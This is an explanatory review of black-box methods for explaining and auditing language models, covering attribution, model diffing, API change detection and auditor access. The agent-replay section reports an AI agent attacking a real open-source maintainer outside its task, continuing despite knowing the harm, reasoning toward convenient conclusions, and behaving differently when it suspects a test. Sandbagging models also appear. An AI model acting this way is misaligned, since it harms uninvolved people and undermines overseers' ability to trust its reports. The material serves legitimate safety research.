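Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of reading questions. They hid random parts of each text and checked how well the surrogate predicted the model's scores. SPEX did up to 20% better on long texts than methods that score each word or sentence separately, and about as well on short texts as methods that enumerate every small combination. Those enumeration methods become far too slow as the text grows.

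Random hiding removes about half the text on average, so this test mainly measures accuracy when much of the text is missing. This probably disadvantages Shapley values, since KernelSHAP gives most weight to versions with almost everything or almost nothing hidden.

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and people have marked the sentences that contain those facts. SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than two rival methods for finding interactions. In one case with 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction was among exactly the three sentences people had marked. The markings show which sentences a person needs, which are not necessarily the ones the model used. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the markings are an awkward standard for interactions because they are a flat list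 and do not specify how the facts combine. It also notes that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

Twenty thousand queries is a lot for one answer, and in *ProxySPEX*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) get equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many. They noticed that when several words interact strongly, smaller groups of those words usually do too. They tested this by removing one word from each of a model's strongest interactions and checking whether the smaller interaction was also among the strongest. It was more than 80% of the time, in 20 examples from a film review task and 20 from an image captioning task.

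Decision trees suit this structure because they add one word at a time. ProxySPEX queries the model on random versions of the text, fits a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and calculates the trees' Fourier terms without further queries. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

| Method | Queries for the 47-word story | What it can show |
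|---|---|---|
| Hiding one word at a time | 48 | The effect of each word when all others are present |
| Shapley values for three sentences | 8 | Exact shares, but only for whole sentences |
| Shapley values for words, 1,000 random orders | About 46,000 | Estimated shares for each word |
| SPEX | About 21,000 | The strongest combinations |
| ProxySPEX, largest budget tested | About 2,100 | The strongest combinations, if smaller ones accompany them |

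The table assumes that each query returns a token probability. An outsider who has to estimate that probability from its frequency in 100 replies would need 100 times as many queries, which would cost about $105 for ProxySPEX.

Butler and colleagues compared the methods with the lasso, which fits one coefficient per word. With the same number of queries, ProxySPEX explained the model's scores about 15% to 25% more faithfully than the lasso on average. SPEX needs many queries to be worthwhile. Even with the largest number in this comparison, it was better than the lasso at finding influential features on only one of four datasets, the film reviews.

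ProxySPEX can fail when a strong interaction is made up of parts with weak effects. In the invented review, the pair "never" and "fails" has a term of 0.35, while the words alone have 0.05 and 0. With only two words, a tree would still find the pair. Among hundreds of words, it would be unlikely to try "never" first, the same problem greedy selection had with parity rules. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their trees do worse on functions whose strong interactions have weak parts. They also acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than one score per word.

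### Attribution from recorded conversations

All these methods query the model again for every answer they explain. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a program on recorded prompts and responses. The trained program takes a prompt, a response and a chosen sentence of that response, and marks the prompt sentences that influenced the chosen sentence, without querying the model again.

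The training has two stages. In the first, a surrogate learns to give each pair of prompt and response a number, called an energy, that is low if the model gave that response to that prompt and higher if the pair is mismatched. The mismatches include responses by people or other models, and parts of one prompt paired with parts of another prompt's response. These mismatches are meant to keep the surrogate from relying only on writing style or a shared topic.

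A second network then learns to select prompt sentences. Let *S* be the sentences it selects, *R* the rest of the prompt, and *T* the chosen part of the response. Training minimises

energy(*S*, *T*) − energy(*R*, *T*) + λ × (number of sentences selected).

The selected sentences should fit the chosen part well, and the rest should fit it badly. The last term, weighted by λ, keeps the selection short. (During training, the network can also select a sentence partially.)

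The gain is largest when there are many answers to explain. If ProxySPEX takes 2,000 queries per answer, explaining 10,000 answers takes 20 million queries, or $10,000 at the 2016 price. The trained network needs no queries once trained. It also works from text alone and can explain one sentence of a long reply.

In return, it assumes that sentences that usually appear together in the records also influence each other. Rezaee and colleagues describe their attribution as observational rather than causal. Suppose a customer's prompt says "I live in Leeds" and the reply recommends a restaurant in Leeds, but the model took the city from an address later in the prompt. The sentence about living in Leeds fits the reply, but deleting it would change nothing. An outsider who suspects this can delete the sentence and query the model again.

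The records also have to come from the model under study, and updating that model could make them obsolete. Rezaee and colleagues partly address this by occasionally sending the model a prompt with the unselected sentences removed during training, and learning from the new response. They found this step optional on standard benchmarks but useful for larger deployments. It adds back some queries, but only during training.

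### Replaying an agent's decision

An *agent* is a language model that works through a long task by using tools such as a command line. Its prompt includes everything that has happened so far, so an outsider who wants to explain one of its actions can edit that history and let the agent continue.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an incident in July 2026. During a hacking test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The maintainer's side refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, and in some runs a faulty task description made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means. Agents took unsanctioned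 actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", as if the person were part of the exercise. An obvious explanation for the attack is that the model mistook a real person for a simulated one. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) announced a study of the attack's causes, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation directly.

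When an agent's history gets too long, software replaces it with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and then made as many as 16 edits to state or suggest that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, that the agent was on the real internet, or that the attack was out of scope. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16, with up to 50 turns per run. Another program simulated the results of every tool the agent used, so nothing reached the internet.

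Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 edits, as it did without them. Järviniemi and colleagues also gave it the same summaries in separate conversations and asked about the attack. From about four edits on, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The edits changed its answers but not its actions, so an attribution computed for its answers would have been wrong for its actions, and vice versa.

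A seventeenth edit, which added to the summary a section explicitly forbidding the attack, had a large effect. Mythos 5 went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs (95% interval about 3% to 31%), so the effect is clear despite the small sample. Järviniemi and colleagues still find the three cases worrying, but note that such a ban would normally appear in the user's or operator's instructions, not in a summary.

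The other 16 edits could still have had an effect. With 25 attacks in 25 runs, the true attack rate could be as low as about 89%. The score measured only whether the attack continued, not whether the agent hesitated for longer first. The edited summary also still contained the agent's earlier plan for the attack. Removing the plan and keeping the 16 edits would show whether the new facts mattered more without it.

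Dividing credit for the outcome among 16 edits would take about 512 runs at ProxySPEX's largest budget, roughly twice the 225 that Järviniemi and colleagues used for each model. If the outcome is the same in every run, however, there is no variation to attribute to the edits.

They interpret the results as a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whichever conclusion lets it finish the task. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons that did not support its answer, and all the clearly invalid reasons favoured a simulation. For example, about 12% of responses cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although the year was 2026. The longer an attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. In 18 of the 25 runs, however, another model judged that the new tool results suggested the maintainer was real.

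This interpretation relies on the models' own statements, which Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge are hard to verify. They also lacked the training information that could confirm the cause. But they had more than query access, since they could read the models' full written reasoning and run the models without the usual filters, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When the question was instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

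A replay explains only one episode, so Järviniemi and colleagues also measured how often models attacked outsiders across 100 invented hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the six other models in 8% or less. These rates may not hold outside a simulation, since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but suspected far more often that they were taking an alignment test, so the experiment cannot separate better behaviour from better recognition of tests.

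## Two versions of Gemini compared through their answers

Järviniemi and colleagues compared models on a behaviour chosen in advance, attacks on outsiders. When a provider releases a new version of a model, users often don't know which behaviours have changed, so they can't choose what to measure. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used language models to search for the changes. They compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with a preview from September 2025. Their global explanation is a list of sentences about how the two versions' answers differ.

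### From pairs of answers to hypotheses

Kempf and colleagues sent both releases the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They then processed the answers in four steps:

1. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each prompt with its two answers and listed differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
2. A program replaced the model names with a placeholder and grouped differences with similar meanings. The placeholder lets "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" join the same cluster.
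3. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each cluster as one hypothesis.
4. The program attributed the hypothesis to whichever release most of the cluster's differences had named. It dropped clusters in which that release had less than 65% of them.

To test the hypotheses, they collected both releases' answers to 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash again) was given the two answers in random order and chose the one that fitted the hypothesis better, or neither. The judge wasn't told which release the hypothesis was about.

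If the judge picks the expected release for *r* of *n* prompts and the other release for *w* of them, then

frequency = (*r* + *w*)/*n*, and accuracy = *r*/(*r* + *w*).

Suppose the hypothesis is "the preview uses more tables" and there are ten prompts. The judge picks the preview three times, the stable version once, and neither six times. The frequency is 4/10, or 40%, and the accuracy is 3/4, or 75%. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

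A single score can hide the difference between the two measures. One such score is (*r* − *w*)/*n*, the number of right picks minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of prompts, which is 0.2 here. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time.

### More tables, more equations

| Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
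|---|---|---|
| The preview uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| The preview uses clear headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |
| The stable version prefers continuous narrative | 84.6% | 15.6% |

The first row means that the judge found a difference in tables on 57 of the 500 prompts and picked the preview for 55 of them. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the change by searching the answers for the characters that produce tables. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Neither change had been documented.

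The hypothesis about headings is less useful for predicting a single answer. The preview's answer was more structured on about 61% of prompts, and the stable version's answer was more structured on about 26%. Many of the other hypotheses were also weak, since their average accuracy was only 63.4%.

Kempf and colleagues also tried a method adapted from Jiang and colleagues, which feeds both Gemini versions' answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal numbers into features people can often interpret, identifies which features each answer activates in Llama. Features that one version's answers activate much more often than the other's become hypotheses about how the versions differ. An outsider can use this method because the only internals it needs are Llama's, and Llama's weights are public.

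This method also detected the tables, but described them as more frequent use of the pipe and hyphen characters. It directly identified the increase in mathematical notation, which the first method had only implied. Its average accuracy on Gemini was higher, at 72.3%, but Kempf and colleagues found the two methods about equally good across all their experiments. The first usually describes behaviour, while the second often describes characters and words.

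*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds even finer differences by identifying groups of words that one model predicts better than another, such as "were" in "if you were". The method requires each model's probability for every word of a supplied text, which few commercial interfaces provide.

### Harmful advice found, a hidden assumption missed

Nobody outside Google had a complete list of the changes in Gemini, so that comparison can't show what the methods missed. Kempf and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on two models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave in a known way.

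The first was a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The first method produced the hypothesis that this model gives "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice, with a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. The accuracy is based on 17 picks, all correct, so the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%. The method also found that the model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original. That hypothesis had a frequency of 82.6%, so someone who read only the most frequent differences would learn about the length but not the harm.

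The second was a Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is female. Neither method detected this, but they did find that the model's answers had become shorter and more repetitive, which was a real side effect of the training.

The training had worked, since the model did show the assumption when asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", which leave the user's gender open and invite an answer that depends on it. Few WildChat prompts do both. Another language model rated all 1,000 prompts for how likely they were to bring out the assumption, and only 57 scored at least four out of five.

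Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Even on these prompts, fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the models was not significant. With one answer per prompt, as in the main experiment, the 57 prompts would yield at most about four such answers from each model, too few to form a cluster that distinguishes the models. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

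The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one of them as assuming a female user.

### VibeCheck and what people prefer

Kempf and colleagues based their first method on *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which also tests whether the differences matter to users. *VibeCheck* defines a "vibe" as an axis along which two texts can differ in a way people notice, such as from formal to friendly. A language model proposes axes from a sample of paired answers, and two other language models judge which answer in each pair is further along each axis. The method keeps an axis if the judges agree well enough and one of the two models being compared consistently scores higher on it. It then looks for new axes in the pairs of answers that the current axes fail to tell apart.

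In real conversations where people had chosen between two answers, Llama 3 70B appeared friendlier, funnier and more willing to be controversial than GPT-4. The axes predicted which model had written which answer 80% of the time, but predicted which answer people preferred only 61% of the time.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared the differences their method found between answers by GPT-3.5 and by humans with those noticed by 200 people. The method found most of the differences that people had noticed, but it missed that GPT-3.5 may invent facts and that it sticks to the literal question. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the GPT model proposing the axes shares these weaknesses.

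### How the prompts shape the description

Anyone who tests many hypotheses will confirm some false ones by chance, as with the 47 words of the trolley story. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the confirmed hypotheses to 5%.

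They applied it to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and looked for side effects with three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Confirmed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 0 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 15 | 0.7 |
| Passages to complete, often about named people or things | 50 | 10 |

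An outsider with only the first set would have found no side effects. The third set showed that the model had become more likely to leave blanks or give wrong facts. The effect was small. When another model scored individual answers against a confirmed hypothesis, it correctly ranked a random pair of answers, one from each version, only 59% of the time on average.

The same procedure did well when the difference was easy to see. Pope and colleagues instructed a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas, and in every run at least one confirmed hypothesis matched the persona. But they had chosen personas that show up in open-ended text, whereas Gemma's hidden assumption rarely showed up there. They also warn that a confirmed hypothesis often combines several claims, some of which may be wrong.

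A single word in a prompt can change whether a tester describes a model as compliant or stubborn. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) asked 45 models to choose between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat. Adding "maybe?" to a suggestion made every model more likely to agree, by 19.6 percentage points on average. Adding "right?" raised agreement by up to 32 points in some models and lowered it by up to 32 points in others, most of them newer.

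Parikh's tests cost a median of three cents per model, so an outsider can afford to repeat them for every release. But providers also change models without announcing a release.

### Has the model changed since?

An explanation describes the model that answered when the outsider collected the data. Statistical tests can show whether the same model is still answering. Chauvin and colleagues use a *permutation test* on token probabilities. Suppose the log probability of a token averages −1.0 over ten requests in March and −1.3 over ten in April. The tester pools the twenty values, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and records the gap between the averages each time. If only one random split in 1,000 produces a gap of at least 0.3, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The full test averages the gaps over all the tokens the interface returns.

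Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes were in models with public weights. The company serving such a model can still alter or replace it, though users might expect these models to be especially stable.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes to a model without using token probabilities. The method sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. The model then nearly always picks the most likely token, so a slight change to its weights usually leaves the answer the same. The exceptions are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. Tiny variations in the computation make the answer alternate between them, and a slight change to the model is enough to break the tie.

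To find such prompts, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get different answers. The regular check then sends five of them, three times each. If both tokens are equally likely, the three answers to a prompt match by chance a quarter of the time, so each of the five prompts gets three matching answers in only one of 1,024 checks. If a change has broken all five ties, each prompt gets three matching answers in every check.

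Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. An explanation of the original model would no longer have described what users of that endpoint received. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, but a wider search found no prompts suitable for these checks on 22% of 131 endpoints.

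A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by measuring how surprising each of 200 answers would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers' different temperatures and hidden instructions shift all the answers together, so the test corrects for a common shift before counting the answers that still look odd. On each of 26 ordinary endpoints, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits.

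When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected it in one setting, which used longer answers from the previous release of the same model. The test requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't check Gemini.

None of these tests identifies what changed in the model's behaviour. An outsider should record the date of every explanation, run a change test that needs few queries alongside it, and repeat the comparison of answers if the test indicates a change.

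### Do auditors need more than queries?

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits require more than query access, and the assumption that Kempf and colleagues missed illustrates their concern. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. An auditor can send many prompts from conservative and liberal users and find no difference in the answers, but another prompt might reveal one. If the auditor instead trains a program to infer the user's politics from the model's internal numbers, and the program fails, Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to those politics. If the program succeeds, however, the auditor learns little, because a model can represent a fact without acting on it.

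They also point out that queries can't separate a model from the filters around it, and that a provider who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. This conflicts with Cen and Alur's claim that query-based audit results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. The guarantee fails if the provider, or the model itself, treats auditors differently from other users.

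The two papers disagree less about what access auditors should have. Cen and Alur call query access the minimum and leave open when an audit needs more, noting that stronger access brings greater risks. Casper and colleagues accept that models could leak but think providers can limit the risk, such as by running auditors' analyses on their own servers or letting auditors work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

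Jessica Rumbelow defended query-based methods for a different reason in a 2022 LessWrong post, *a case for model agnostic interpretability*. They only change inputs and observe outputs, so they work on any system, even "a set of water filled pipes". Methods designed for today's neural networks might be useless if dangerous AI turns out to have a different architecture.

One commenter replied that a method can use a model's internals and still work on new architectures. Another thought that very general descriptions of models rarely allow useful conclusions. A third imagined a classifier that recognises dolphins by the blue background when they are in water and by their shape otherwise. Someone who tested only pictures taken in water would find only the first rule. The commenter suggested finding the circuit that responds to those pictures and proving mathematically which conditions activate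 it. This would show where the background rule stops applying, but the commenter did not demonstrate it. Someone who can only query the model could also find the second rule by pasting dolphins onto other backgrounds, but would have to think of doing so.

In the Gemma experiment, 1,000 ordinary prompts did not reveal the assumption but a question about wedding clothes did, so queries were enough for someone who already suspected it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it too. They do not consider their methods well enough tested to serve as a safety audit on their own.

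Even specialists have trouble finding hidden behaviour in models. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes two contests from 2025. In one, teams searched for 52 hidden biases, and some failed after tens of hours. In the other, auditors had to determine which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified only one correctly.

Kocher and colleagues' own method needs the models' next-token scores, not just their text, but it doesn't need their weights. It runs a fine-tuned model and its original on ordinary web text and compares their scores for every possible next token. The tokens whose scores rise most often tend to reveal the topic of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they included "Cake", even though the web text was unrelated to cakes. On models with hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third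 of the biases, without prompts aimed at them.

An AI agent trying to work out what a model had been trained on did better with such lists than with lists from an earlier method that reads the model's internal activations, so deeper access does not always produce better evidence. Ordinary customers can't use the new method on most commercial models, because providers return the probabilities of a few tokens at most. But a provider could give auditors the scores for every token from both versions without sharing either model's weights.
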